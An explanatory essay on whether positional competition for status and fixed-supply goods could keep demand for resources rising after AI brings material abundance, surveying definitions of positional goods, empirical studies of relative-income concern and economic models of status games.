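# Positional competition and unending demand for resources in a world of advanced AI

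## What is positional competition, and how could it outlast material abundance?

Positional competition is rivalry over things that only some people can have, however much a society produces, such as first place in a ranking, a house on a short stretch of good coast, or the top job in a firm. Nature or simple arithmetic limits the number of some of these things, while others lose their appeal once everybody owns one. If people, firms and states also want to be ahead of one another, they may keep seeking more land, energy and computing power long after machines can make whatever people need. Many forecasts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) assume instead that demand will level off at that point.

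In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a hundred years the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times its 1930 level. He calculated that capital growing by 2 per cent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and technical efficiency was also improving by more than 1 per cent a year. Barring major wars and a large rise in population, he expected humanity to have solved "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, by about 2030, or to have the solution in sight. People could then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, mostly to keep themselves contented.

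Keynes anticipated the objection that human needs seem insatiable, and he divided them into two classes. People feel absolute needs whatever the situation of their fellows, but feel relative needs only if satisfying them "lifts us above, makes us feel superior to, our fellows". He conceded that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general level, but based his forecast of a fifteen-hour week on absolute needs alone. Later in the essay he treated the desire for superiority as a moral matter. He predicted that once accumulating wealth lost its social importance, people would regard the love of money as a kind of illness and no longer applaud those who still chased riches. His forecast therefore depends on a prediction about esteem as well as one about output, and he offered little support for the prediction about esteem except confidence. He found the behaviour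 of the rich of his own day "very depressing" as a guide to what leisure would bring, but felt sure that everyone else would do better. Working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, according to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*.

AI has revived the hope. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and humanoid robots, said in Davos in January 2026 that robots would "saturate human needs" (Euronews, 2026). According to the World Economic Forum transcript, he also predicted that people would eventually be unable to think of anything more to ask a robot for. In July he told *The Economist* that money would not matter by 2036. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the argument that people want money for goods and services, and machines will produce more of both than anyone could consume. That argument works for whatever robots can make more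 of. But money also determines who gets the things that nobody can make more of, and an abundance of manufactured goods doesn't remove the need to allocate them.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, took the opposite view the same month. TechSpot reported that he did not expect AI to bring a four-hour workweek, because people always want more and "it's like a relative game". He also said people have a real desire to create and to feel useful, which has nothing to do with rank. In August, Michael Saylor, founder of the software firm Strategy, made a purely positional argument that as necessities become cheap, spending will shift to scarce things that confer status, because not everybody can have a house in the Hamptons. Fore (2026) notes in *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* that Strategy has put Bitcoin at the centre of its business, so Saylor gains if the public comes to believe in scarce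 assets.

Other critics of Musk worry instead about distribution. The investor Vinod Khosla replied, in Lichtenberg's account, that money would cease to matter "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Altman also expects money to matter in ten years, and IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman Rejects Elon Musk's AI Utopia* (2026) attributes this to his view that AI is more likely to concentrate wealth than to spread it. A generous enough government could in principle answer both of these objections but not Saylor's, because even a perfectly equal society would have only so many houses by the sea.

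### Three meanings of "positional good"

Writers use the term "positional good" in at least three ways, which the philosopher Jens Jørund Tyssedal distinguishes in *What is a positional good?* (2025). The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never quite defined it. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch meant a scarce good whose supply nobody can expand by much, at least in the short or medium term and without spoiling it. The limit can be physical, as with Old Master paintings and natural landscapes, or social. A status symbol stops being one when it becomes common, and a resort stops being undiscovered once enough tourists find it, even if the place itself hasn't changed. Hirsch called such goods positional because access to them depends on a person's position in something else, usually income or qualifications. Two homes for sale in an attractive neighbourhood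 go to the two highest bidders, whether the bidders are all poor or all rich.

Hirsch built on a short 1958 essay by the economist Roy Harrod, who asked whether growth could end in general satiation, the point beyond which more of a good adds nothing to its user's satisfaction. Harrod doubted it could because of what he called oligarchic wealth, meaning pleasures the majority could never have, such as living in the most desirable part of New York.

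The American economist Robert H. Frank, whose usage now dominates in economics, defines a positional good differently, as one whose value depends relatively heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. Such a good need not be in fixed supply. A family may judge its house by those around it even as builders add more. Nor does the comparison need to involve status. In Tyssedal's example, a pair of headphones sounds worse after its owner has tried a better pair. Frank's concept overlaps with Hirsch's at the top of the scale, where the number of first places is limited, so the comparative goods people most want are also in fixed supply.

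Philosophers usually use Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift's 2006 definition, which calls a good positional if its absolute value to its owner, meaning what it actually does for them, depends on the owner's place in the distribution of that good. Legal representation is one of their examples. A lawyer is worth less to a litigant whose opponent has hired a better one, even if neither party feels envy. Education and the means of political influence are positional in the same way. Health is partly positional because healthy applicants have an edge in the competition for jobs.

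To distinguish the meanings of "positional good", Tyssedal proposes calling Hirsch's concept fixed-supply goods, Frank's comparative goods, and Brighouse and Swift's place-value goods. These plainer names are worth adopting, with the unqualified "positional good" covering all three. Applying each definition to the same good shows how they differ.

| | Fixed-supply good (Hirsch) | Comparative good (Frank) | Place-value good (Brighouse and Swift) |
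|---|---|---|---|
| Beachfront plot | Yes. The coast is finite, and denser building spoils it. | In part. A swim is as pleasant whatever the neighbours own, though the house on the plot invites comparison. | Barely, and only so far as the address itself impresses people. |
| Luxury watch | Yes as a badge of wealth, which works only while few people wear one. No as a timekeeper. | Yes. Its appeal lies in outclassing other watches. | Yes for the prestige, which shrinks as others buy finer ones. |
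| Place at a selective university | Yes. A university that took everyone would not be selective. | Largely. Applicants rate it against other universities. | Yes. The degree helps its holder get a job so far as rivals lack one as good. What the student learned keeps its value. |

Positional competition can arise without vanity. People with no envy or interest in status would still bid against one another for a beachfront plot because they like the sea. Tyssedal thinks Frank's concept misses that wasteful competition can arise even when nobody is comparing anything. Competition over watches, by contrast, would collapse if people stopped noticing what others wore. Psychological findings about how much people care about rank are therefore much more useful for understanding the future market for watches than the market for beachfront land.

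Brighouse and Swift claimed that when the people with the most of a positional good lose some of it, those with the least benefit in some respect. Tyssedal tests the claim on ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If the gaps vanish, employers need another way of choosing, which may or may not favour those who used to come last. Hirsch had earlier argued that more schooling for everyone does not create more good jobs. An excellent AI tutor for every child would presumably teach children a great deal without itself changing the number of good jobs.

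### Crowding, auctions and longer obstacle courses

Hirsch saw three possible outcomes when too many people want a good in fixed supply. In one, nothing restricts access, so the good becomes crowded and gets worse. His example is the suburb. Households leave the city for more space and to be near open country, others follow until the neighbourhood fills up, and then a newer suburb goes up beyond it and cuts it off from the fields. Each family made a sensible decision given what it knew, but together they produced a place that none of them had chosen.

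If property rights or zoning rules restrict access, buyers in effect bid against each other in an auction, and the price rises until there are only as many bidders as goods. Hirsch had in mind leisure land, the country plots that city people buy for their holidays.

Jobs are not openly sold to the highest bidder, so employers screen applicants instead. As more people acquire the usual qualification, employers ask for a higher one, and candidates spend extra years in education to get jobs that an earlier generation got with less. Hirsch called this a lengthening of the obstacle course. He described competition for positional goods as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is another's loss, but thought the result was usually worse than zero-sum because people use so many resources competing. Tyssedal qualifies this slightly, noting that the game need not be strictly zero-sum where supply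 is only nearly fixed, since a few more houses can be built without harming the neighbourhood.

### Using up resources and moving money

Positional competition is hardest to call wasteful when the goods are auctioned. In a column for Econlib, the economist John V. C. Nye imagines that the ten best locations in Manhattan always go to its ten wealthiest residents. As everyone's income grows, the prices of those ten homes rise steeply, but the same ten people keep living in them. The same holds for the hundred most wanted Picassos, whether the gap between the hundredth bidder and the next is wide or narrow. Nye calls this a sort of "natural taxation", in which the rich pay more and more for what they would have had anyway.

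He is describing a transfer. Suppose a buyer pays a price *p* for something that took labour, energy and materials worth *c* to provide. The resources in *c* are used up, while the rest of the price, *p* − *c*, moves from the buyer to the seller, who can spend it. For a bare plot by the sea, *c* is close to nothing. If richer bidders push its price from £1 million to £10 million, £9 million more changes hands, but society uses no more concrete, electricity or working time than before. The seller's gain is a scarcity rent, which is income from owning something whose supply cannot grow. The obstacle course is at the other extreme. The additional years of study, the teaching and the lecture halls all belong to *c*, including those used by candidates who fail to get the job. A luxury watch falls somewhere between, with the craftsman's hours and the gold in *c* and the premium for the name in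 the transfer.

Transfers can still use up resources indirectly. People who want to outbid others may work longer hours, which Hirsch called "the rat race at the societal level". Nye agrees that the richest must work harder to stay where they are, but argues that the whole economy benefits from their investments. Which of them is right depends on how the bidders earn their money. A surgeon who takes on more patients to afford the plot gives up some leisure, but the patients are better off. If she earned the same sum from lawsuits in which each side merely matched the other's lawyers, there would be much less benefit to offset the lost leisure. High prices also encourage people to build substitutes, such as towers with a view of the sea, which use up concrete.

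### The argument in four steps

Claims about an age of abundance usually confuse post-scarcity with the absence of all scarcity. Post-scarcity, in the sense that forecasts can best support, means that everyone's absolute wants, such as food, warmth and health, are met at negligible cost. Other things could still be scarce. Unending demand is demand that keeps rising as the capacity to produce rises, with no level at which all parties stop, although the land, metal and sunlight that physically exist still limit it. Rising prices alone do not make demand unending in this sense, because bids for a Picasso could climb for ever without anyone mining another tonne of copper.

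The case for thinking that positional competition will outlast material abundance then goes as follows.

1. Absolute wants can be met. They have a point of satiation, and AI and robots could bring everyone to it. Keynes and Musk both believe this, and the argument grants it to them. Should it be false, because people want ever more ordinary goods for their own sake, demand would have no end either, but rivalry would not be the reason.

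2. Wants for standing, and for the fixed-supply goods that standing secures, cannot all be met. Only one competitor can come first, and only so many plots touch the sea. That much is arithmetic. Whether people will go on minding is a question of fact, and the step loses most of its force if the concern for rank fades as they grow richer, at least for goods like the watch.

3. The pursuit of standing uses up labour, energy and materials. Longer obstacle courses do this, and so does any rivalry that one side wins by building or hiring more than the other. An auction for a fixed number of plots mostly does not, so a world in which rivals did nothing except bid for old paintings and good addresses would have soaring prices and quite modest demand for resources.

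4. AI raises the capacity to pursue standing. Cheap machine labour lets a household commission a grander house, a litigant file more motions and a state equip a larger army. Their rivals can do the same, and if the gains cancel out, nobody is any nearer to a point where stopping is safe or satisfying. The step fails if the contests that matter turn on something AI cannot multiply, or if the rivals find a way to hold back together.

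If all four steps hold, people, firms and governments in a post-scarcity society could keep asking for more, however much it produced.

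## How much do people care about relative standing, and does the concern fade as they grow richer?

Keynes expected people to stop admiring the pursuit of wealth once they had enough, though he conceded that the desire for superiority might be insatiable. Researchers have since measured that desire by asking people to choose between hypothetical worlds, testing how their reported happiness varies with other people's incomes, and tracking what households buy when someone nearby gets richer. Most people care about relative standing, though much more for some goods than for others. The concern shows little sign of fading with wealth, but almost all the evidence comes from societies only a few times richer than Keynes's.

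### Choosing between imaginary worlds

In *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with identical prices. In one they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half picked the first world, giving up half their purchasing power to be ahead. Answers to similar questions about other things varied widely, with respondents caring most about their relative position in attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least about their position in holiday time.

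Later surveys in other countries found a similar ordering. In *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (2007), Fredrik Carlsson and colleagues put choices of this sort to a random sample of Swedes. They found that income and cars were highly positional in Frank's comparative sense, car safety much less so, and leisure perhaps not at all. In Costa Rica, Francisco Alpizar and colleagues (2005) found a less sharp difference between positional and non-positional goods. Their respondents cared somewhat about having better holidays and insurance than others, and also valued houses and cars for their own sake.

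People generally compare what others can see. This affects resource use because houses and cars take a lot of material, while leisure takes almost none. Someone who compares houses but not holidays has a reason to work longer and build a bigger house than they would if nobody were looking, which is one way the rat race that Hirsch described can start.

The obvious weakness of these surveys is that respondents' choices have no real consequences. Respondents may also not fully believe the assurance about prices. In real life, people with higher incomes can outbid others for goods in fixed supply, such as beachfront plots, so a preference for being relatively rich can come from wanting those goods as well as from wanting to feel superior to the neighbours.

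### Happiness and other people's incomes

Erzo Luttmer's *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005) compares people's reported happiness with average earnings where they live, rather than relying on hypothetical choices. The data come from American interviews between 1987 and 1994 with 8,944 adults living in couples, who rated their happiness from 1 to 7, according to the World Database of Happiness' entry *Luttmer (2005)*. Among people with the same income, those in higher-earning areas were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in a person's own income, which, taken literally, implies that a pay rise for everybody in an area would have made nobody there happier.

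But neighbours' incomes also affect people in ways other than comparison. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) lists public goods, the cost of living and what people infer about their own prospects from others' success, along with direct comparison or altruism. The paper uses Gallup data on Americans' well-being and health, and finds that higher incomes in a person's own postcode went with greater well-being, while higher incomes across the wider metropolitan area went with less. A rich postcode can mean better schools and parks, but a rich region mostly means higher rents. Luttmer's areas each had at least 100,000 residents, so they were closer in size to a region than to a street, and part of what he measured may have been the cost of housing.

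Another line of work asks whether people care about the gap between their income and the average, or simply about their place in the order. Boyce, Brown and Moore, in *Money and Happiness* (2010), analysed 86,679 answers that about 12,000 British adults gave between 1997 and 2004. They calculated each person's rank as

*R* = (*i* − 1) / (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of people in the group and *i* − 1 is the number who earn less. The rank runs from 0 for the lowest earner to 1 for the highest. After allowing for age, health, work and family circumstances, they found a difference of 0.29 standard deviations in life satisfaction between bottom and top. When they put rank and the logarithm of income into the same equation, rank kept all its predictive power and income had none.

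That result is less decisive than it sounds, because within one country in one year a person's rank is just their income measured on a different scale. The test therefore largely compares two curves fitted to the same data, and the results were close: rank explained 8.38 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction and log income 8.26 per cent. Stronger support comes from ranking people within their own region, age group, or sex and level of education, where two people on the same income can hold different ranks. Rank still predicted life satisfaction better than income did. The same was true when Boyce and colleagues followed individuals over time, but the coefficient on rank fell to 0.06, about a fifth of its former size. They also acknowledge that people might judge their happiness by comparing it with other people's, in which case rank would affect how they answer the survey more than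 how they feel.

Boyce and colleagues estimated that people give 1.75 times as much weight to those who earn more than them as to those who earn less. If *a* people earn less than you and *b* earn more, your plain rank is close to *a* / (*a* + *b*), but the best fit to their data was *a* / (*a* + 1.75*b*). On this estimate, someone exactly in the middle feels as if they stood at 0.36 rather than 0.5. People who compare mainly upwards don't stop comparing after passing most of their rivals, since there is nearly always somebody further up.

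### A salary website and a random email

Correlations of this kind always leave some doubt about what causes what. In 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* newspaper put the pay of every California state employee online. In an experiment reported in *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) emailed a random selection of staff at three University of California campuses to tell them the site existed, then surveyed all staff a few days later. The email raised the share of staff who had used the site from about 19 per cent to nearly 50 per cent. At the campus where they asked what people had looked up, 87 per cent of the new users had checked the pay of colleagues in their own department.

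In theory, learning that colleagues earn more could please workers, if they take it as a sign of what they might earn one day, or upset them, if they care about relative pay. Among the 6,411 people whose answers Card and colleagues could match to salary records, those paid below the median for their department and type of job became less satisfied, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The share of them who said they were very likely to look for another job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. Most people who received the email never opened the site, so the effect on those who did could be as much as 3.6 times larger. Workers paid above the median became no more satisfied. A worker's rank in the department predicted the reaction better than the size of the pay gap did.

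Only about one employee in five answered the survey. To check whether the phrase "pay inequality" in the email had made low-paid employees unhappy, the economists sent another group a similar message that linked only to the salaries of top administrators, and it had no such effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the disappointment lasted, or whether it came from wounded pride or a sense of unfair treatment. Still, the asymmetry matters because when moving up brings little pleasure and falling behind hurts, people can keep competing to avoid a loss even if none of them enjoys it.

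### When comparison changes what people buy

Unhappiness about rank affects resource use only if it changes what people do. The cleanest evidence that it does comes from the Dutch Postcode Lottery, which each week picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the participants who live there. Because the draw is random, the winners' neighbours should be like everybody else except that they live near a winner. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues (2011), in *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and Their Neighbors*, found that winners spent extra mainly on cars and other durable goods, and that the vast majority of those who won the BMW sold it.

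Having an immediate neighbour win raised a household's chance of buying a car in the next six months by close to 7 percentage points and made its main car about half a year newer, according to a passage of the working paper that the economist Chris Blattman quoted on his blog. Yet Card and colleagues note that the same research team found no fall in the neighbours' happiness. People can evidently buy a car in response to a neighbour's win without reporting that they are less happy, so happiness surveys may miss some of the behaviour that drives demand. The neighbours could also have acted for reasons other than rivalry. For instance, talk of cars on the street could have reminded them that theirs was old.

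In *Trickle-Down Consumption*, Bertrand and Morse (2016) found that US households outside the top of the income distribution spend a larger share of their income where the rich earn and spend more. The extra spending goes disproportionately to visible goods and services, as one would expect if people were trying to keep up. In a working-paper version, they estimated that by the mid-2000s middle-income households would have saved between 2.6 and 3.2 per cent more if top incomes had grown only as fast as the median. Higher local prices and better prospects could produce part of the pattern, and Bertrand and Morse conclude only that such factors cannot explain all of it.

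Houses offer a more concrete test, because researchers can work out who can see what. *The McMansion Effect* (Bellet, 2019) combined three decades of American housing surveys with the locations of three million suburban houses. When builders put up very large homes nearby, existing owners became less satisfied with their own houses but no less satisfied with the neighbourhood. This happened only when the new houses stood close enough to the road to be noticeable. Owners exposed to them were also more likely to extend their homes and borrow more. In an earlier version, Bellet estimated that without such imitation the ratio of mortgage debt to income would have been 25 percentage points lower just before the 2008 financial crisis.

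If the houses at the ninetieth percentile grew by 10 per cent, neighbours would need 10 per cent more space to be as pleased with their homes as before, according to a press article reposted by Architexturez. Owners of houses in the second-largest tier minded most. American suburban houses have become much bigger since 1980 while satisfaction with them has stayed level, and comparison of this strength would account for it. Economists call the loss one person's spending causes others by lowering their relative standing a positional externality. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Bigger isn't always better* presents Bellet's suburbs as an example, in which the owners of bigger houses like them more while satisfaction across the suburb declines as the average house grows. However, Bellet said in Route Fifty's *Are McMansions Making Everyone Unhappy?* (2019) that neighbourhoods with such houses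 might have better schools, which could raise life satisfaction in the long run.

Families compete over their children's education most intensely in South Korea, where about three-quarters of pupils receive private tuition and families spend on average 9.2 per cent of their income on education for each child. In *Status Externalities in Education and Low Birth Rates in Korea*, Kim, Tertilt and Yum (2024) tested whether families spend partly because others do, using changes in the late-night curfews that regional authorities impose on cram schools. The curfews mostly affected richer families, since few poorer children attend so late, but when richer families cut their spending, poorer ones spent less too.

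Kim and colleagues then built a model in which parents care how well educated their children are compared with other people's children, and fitted it to Korean data. Competition makes each child more expensive, so parents have fewer. Without it, the model puts births 28 per cent higher, and childlessness in the poorest fifth of families falls from 5 per cent to less than 1 per cent. These are model estimates for women born between 1970 and 1975, who had 1.9 children on average, so they don't directly explain the fall in Korea's fertility rate to 0.72 by 2023. The economists got similar results when they replaced the concern for status with a scarcity of university places. The spending could therefore come from parents who don't care about status but know that a tutor's value depends on whether other candidates have one.

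Mahler, Tertilt and Yum (2025), in *Policy Concerns in an Era of Low Fertility*, extend the argument to other rich countries. Birth rates are lower in countries where parents worry more about education and raise their children more intensively. Within the United States, they are lower in counties where people have more Facebook friends who are richer than themselves, and in regions with fiercer competition for college. Mahler and colleagues call this evidence suggestive and do not claim to show cause and effect. If they are right, rivalry raises spending on each child but reduces the number of children, so it could either raise or lower a society's total demand for resources.

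### Does money matter only relatively?

The economist Richard Easterlin pointed out in 1974 that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country, but that countries don't seem to become happier as they grow richer. Relative standing explains this pattern. If only rank matters, growth cannot raise average happiness, because one person can move up only if another moves down. Boyce and colleagues drew this conclusion from their results.

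Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the premise in *Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (2008). Using data on many more countries, they found that people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, and that the relationship between happiness and the logarithm of income has about the same slope between countries as within them. They also found signs that happiness rises as countries' economies grow. They took this as evidence of a clear role for absolute income and a more limited one for comparison with others. Easterlin and colleagues replied in *The Happiness–Income Paradox Revisited* (2010) that happiness rises and falls with income during booms and recessions, but that the link disappears over ten years or more.

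A little algebra helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that a person's happiness depends on

*a* ln *y* + *b* ln(*y* / *Y*),

where *y* is the person's income, *Y* is the average income of those they compare themselves with, *a* measures the weight of absolute income and *b* the weight of relative income. Between two people in the same country, the slope is *a* + *b*. If everyone's income doubles, *y* / *Y* stays the same and happiness rises only by *a* ln 2. Easterlin's claim is that *a* is close to zero. Stevenson and Wolfers's claim is that the slope between countries, which should reflect *a* alone, is about as steep as *a* + *b*, which leaves little room for *b*.

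That inference assumes that people compare themselves only with their compatriots. If Kenyans also compare their lives with what they see of Americans' lives, relative income affects the slope between countries too. Trends over time can also mislead, because people may raise their standards as they get richer and keep rating their lives 7 out of 10 even as those lives improve. Average ratings would then stay flat even though *a* is positive.

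Happiness can rise steadily with income even if rank matters a lot. Suppose *a*, the weight on the log of a person's own income, is 0.1, and *b*, the weight on the log of their income relative to others', is 0.2. A person whose income doubles while others' incomes stay the same gains about 0.21 in happiness. If everyone's income doubles, each person gains about 0.07. Happiness rises in both cases, but two-thirds of the gain when only one person's income doubles comes from moving ahead of others. Such a person has strong reasons to compete even in a society where growth makes everyone happier.

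The same holds for a more recent argument over whether happiness stops rising at some income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being levelled off at about $75,000 a year, although their overall judgement of their lives kept improving. Matthew Killingsworth (2021) used phones to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt at random moments, and found no levelling off. Kahneman and Killingsworth worked through the conflict with the psychologist Barbara Mellers in *Income and Emotional Well-Being: A Conflict Resolved* (2023). They concluded that a plateau exists only among the unhappiest 15 to 20 per cent of people, whose remaining troubles money doesn't relieve. For everyone else, happiness kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of income. All these comparisons are within one country, so they estimate *a* + *b* together. They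 are evidence against satiation, but don't show whether richer Americans are happier because of what they can buy or because they are ahead of others.

### The very rich, and people richer than anyone today

The rivalry described here would fade with affluence only if comparison mattered less to richer people or in richer societies. The few studies on this mostly suggest the opposite. In *Does Positional Concern Matter in Poor Societies?* (2012), Alpaslan Akay and colleagues gave farmers in rural Ethiopia choices like those in the Harvard survey and found much less concern for relative position than surveys in rich countries had. Poor people need the absolute gains more. Bellet found that in American suburbs, owners of the second-largest houses are more sensitive to the largest houses than owners of mid-sized houses are.

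Surveys of people with very large fortunes are scarce, because such people are few and hard to reach. Grant Donnelly and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires for *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (2018). Only those with more than about $8 million in one sample and $10 million in the other were happier than less wealthy millionaires, and only slightly. Killingsworth (2024) compared surveys of the wealthy with his own data and found a much larger difference. The wealthy were considerably happier than people earning over $500,000 a year, and the gap between the wealthy and middle earners was wider than the gap between middle earners and the poor. Michael Norton, one of Donnelly's co-authors, told *The Atlantic* that people at every level of wealth said they would need two or three times as much money to be perfectly happy. Their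 answers suggest unending demand but not necessarily rivalry, since people who simply got used to each new level of comfort would answer the same way.

Incomes in the richest countries have risen by roughly the four to eight times that Keynes forecast, yet people there still buy cars after a neighbour's lottery win and borrow to match the house next door. His prediction that the love of money would lose its respectability at about this point has not come true. Nobody measured positional concern in 1930, so we don't know whether it has weakened somewhat since then. It seems reasonable to expect that people two or three times richer than today's Swedes or Americans would still compare themselves with one another. For societies a hundred times richer, we have only an analogy with today's rich. It is imperfect because the rich now live among poorer people and get better treatment, safer streets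 and better schools for being ahead. Part of the concern for rank is a sensible response to those advantages. AI could make some of them available to everyone, which would leave less to compete for, but coveted jobs and addresses would stay scarce.

Even if concern for relative standing never fades, the resources people use to pursue it will depend on what they compete over. Research has focused on money and houses partly because they are easy to measure. When Solnick and Hemenway asked about a wider range of things, people cared even more about being better-looking than others and about a supervisor's praise. Experiments by Alex Imas and Kristóf Madarász suggest that people also value an object more when others who want it can't have it. A rich society in which people competed mainly for praise would need far less steel and electricity than one in which they competed over the size of their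 houses. Existing surveys and experiments don't show which kind of competition much richer people would choose.

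## Can status-seeking make demand grow without limit?

Economists can model what would happen if people became far richer than they are today and still cared about rank. In one influential model, people who grow richer together spend more and more on trying to outdo one another, but none of them moves up. How much labour and material they use depends on how they judge who is ahead and what they must give up to get ahead.

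### A game of status

*Running to Keep in the Same Place* (Hopkins and Kornienko, 2004) treats ordinary shopping as a game. Each person divides their income between a visible good, such as a car, and consumption that nobody else sees. Status is a person's rank in visible spending, so the satisfaction they get from a car depends on what everybody else drives.

The poorest person will come last anyway, so they have no reason to spend extra on show. The next person up must spend a little more to stay ahead, and each person further up must spend a little more again. Each of them raises visible spending until the last pound spent on rank is worth only as much as the private consumption it displaces. Richer people miss that pound less, so they spend more, and the order of visible spending matches the order of incomes. Everyone ends up with the rank their income would have given them anyway, but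 all except the poorest have spent more on show than they would have if nobody cared about rank.

Hopkins and Kornienko (2010), in *Which Inequality?*, extend the game to prizes such as university places and good jobs, which go in order to the best performers. With their notation simplified, equilibrium spending follows

d*x* / d*r* = *R* / (*P* − *V*),

where *x* is what the person at rank *r* spends on competing, *R* is that person's gain from a slightly higher rank, *P* is the value of another unit of private consumption, and *V* is the direct enjoyment of another unit of the visible good. Spending climbs steeply from one rank to the next when a higher place brings a large gain, or when people give up little of value to compete for it. Hopkins and Kornienko prove that all the contestants would be better off if they agreed to do less. They add that the rest of society may still benefit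 from the contest if the effort itself is useful.

If incomes rise at every rank, spending on the contest for status rises at every rank above the lowest, and the ranking doesn't change. Hopkins and Kornienko found in their 2002 working paper that people in a more affluent society spend a larger share of their income on the positional good. In the 2004 version, they add that utility is lower at each level of income, because a person whose income stays the same while others' incomes rise falls in the ranking.

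*Status, Affluence, and Inequality* (2009), by the same economists, shows that growth can still make everyone better off in this model, provided that all incomes rise and the gaps between them do not shrink. Narrower income gaps make rivals easier to overtake, which sharpens the competition, so the poor are worse off in a more equal society. Narrowing the gaps between the prizes has the opposite effect, because there is less to win. An equal income for everyone, paid for by AI, would therefore make this kind of rivalry fiercer if the best jobs and university places stayed as far ahead of the rest as they are now.

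### A worked example

Hopkins and Kornienko show that spending on rank rises with income, which is weaker than showing that it rises for ever. A simple example goes further. Suppose that everyone is identical, and that one unit of ordinary consumption satisfies each person's absolute wants completely. People work a fraction *h* of their available time and would produce *w* units if they worked all of it, so each of them makes *wh* units. They spend what is left after the first unit, *s* = *wh* − 1, on status goods. Each person's utility is

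ln(1 − *h*) + *b* ln(*s* / *S*),

where *S* is average status spending and *b* is the weight of standing compared with leisure. A little more work costs 1 / (1 − *h*) in lost leisure and brings *bw* / (*wh* − 1) in standing. People stop where the two are equal, which gives

*h* = (*b* + 1/*w*) / (1 + *b*).

If *b* = 0.25 and *w* = 2, people work 0.60 of their time and each produces 1.2 units. If AI raises *w* to 200, they work 0.204 of their time and each produces 40.8 units. Without the status term, each person would make only one unit, and the share of time worked would fall from 0.5 to 0.005. With it, that share can never fall below *b* / (1 + *b*), or 0.2, however productive people become. Output therefore keeps growing as productivity rises, even though everyone's absolute wants were satisfied at the start.

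Nobody gets ahead, because everyone spends the same amount and *s* / *S* is always 1. When *w* is 200, each person makes 39.8 units of status goods. If everyone made half as many, their standing would be unchanged and they would work about a tenth of their time instead of a fifth. But anyone who did so alone would lose 0.17 in standing and gain only 0.12 in leisure.

The example also shows that rivalry is hard to recognise from behaviour. Since ln(*s* / *S*) is ln *s* − ln *S*, and no individual can change the average *S*, a solitary collector who enjoyed owning more, with utility *b* ln *s*, would work the same hours as the rivals. The collector would be much happier with the extra 39.6 units, whereas the rivals gain only the additional free time. Both would produce ever-rising output, so that alone is not evidence that people are competing.

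### What counts as being ahead

In this example people care about the ratio between their own spending and the average. Suppose instead that they care about the absolute gap, and replace the status term with *b*(*s* − *S*). While *w* is below 5, people give up no leisure for status and meet only their ordinary wants. Above 5, *h* = 1 − 1/(*bw*), which rises towards the maximum as *w* grows. A more productive hour now adds more to a person's lead over the average, and each extra unit of lead adds the same amount of status. With ratios, by contrast, doubling output adds the same amount of status whether a person starts from 1 unit or 1,000.

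A third possibility is that status comes from a badge that costs almost nothing to make. Xiao (2026), in *Allocating Positional Goods*, studies sellers of goods like this, such as credit cards, priority boarding and digital collectibles. A higher tier can cost virtually nothing extra to produce, since its value lies in ranking above the others, and sellers still profit from offering many tiers. In Xiao's model, buyers as a group do best if everyone pays for a distinct rank and the money is then returned to them in equal shares.

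With that arrangement added to the example, people need to make only one unit each, so they work 1/*w* of their time, as they would if nobody cared about status. Badge prices rise, as in Nye's auction of Manhattan homes, until nobody thinks a better badge is worth another hour's work. The average payment is *b*(*w* − 1) units of ordinary goods, which is 0.25 when *w* is 2 and almost 50 when *w* is 200.

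The table gives the share of time worked and then output per person, with *b* = 0.25 throughout.

| What people care about | *w* = 2 | *w* = 20 | *w* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary wants | 0.50; 1 | 0.05; 1 | 0.005; 1 |
| Ratio to average status spending | 0.60; 1.2 | 0.24; 4.8 | 0.204; 40.8 |
| Gap over average status spending | 0.50; 1 | 0.80; 16 | 0.98; 196 |
| A badge that costs nothing to make | 0.50; 1 | 0.05; 1 | 0.005; 1 |

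The badge uses few of society's resources only if people pay for it with money. Xiao points out that people can also compete for status through effort, as when employees work to climb a hierarchy or students to outperform their classmates. The time they spend, unlike money, cannot be returned. An old argument holds that status goods must be wasteful to work. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who coined "conspicuous consumption", thought that lavish spending earns respect because it proves that a person is rich enough to waste things. But an expensive badge proves this just as well if everyone knows what it cost, and buying it only transfers money.

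The gap version is extreme because it assumes that extending a lead never becomes less appealing. *Cardinal Sins?* (Hopkins, 2021) works out a milder version in which people divide their income between visible and private consumption, with diminishing returns to each. If each unit of lead over the average counts as much as half a unit of the good itself, someone on an average income spends 60 per cent of it on visible consumption, compared with 50 per cent if nobody made comparisons. These shares are the same at any general level of income, so visible consumption grows exactly as fast as the economy. If the average income doubles but one person's stays the same, that person's visible share rises to 70 per cent.

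Whether people care about rank or distance also determines whose spending affects them. If they care only about rank, each person's spending depends on those below them, so bigger mansions for the very rich change nothing for the middle class. Hopkins notes that this contradicts Bertrand and Morse's evidence that people spend more where the rich spend more. The one study he knows of that tests rank against distance found that a mixture of the two fits best. It is therefore still unclear whether, as machines made people more productive, they would work more or, as in the ratio version, less.

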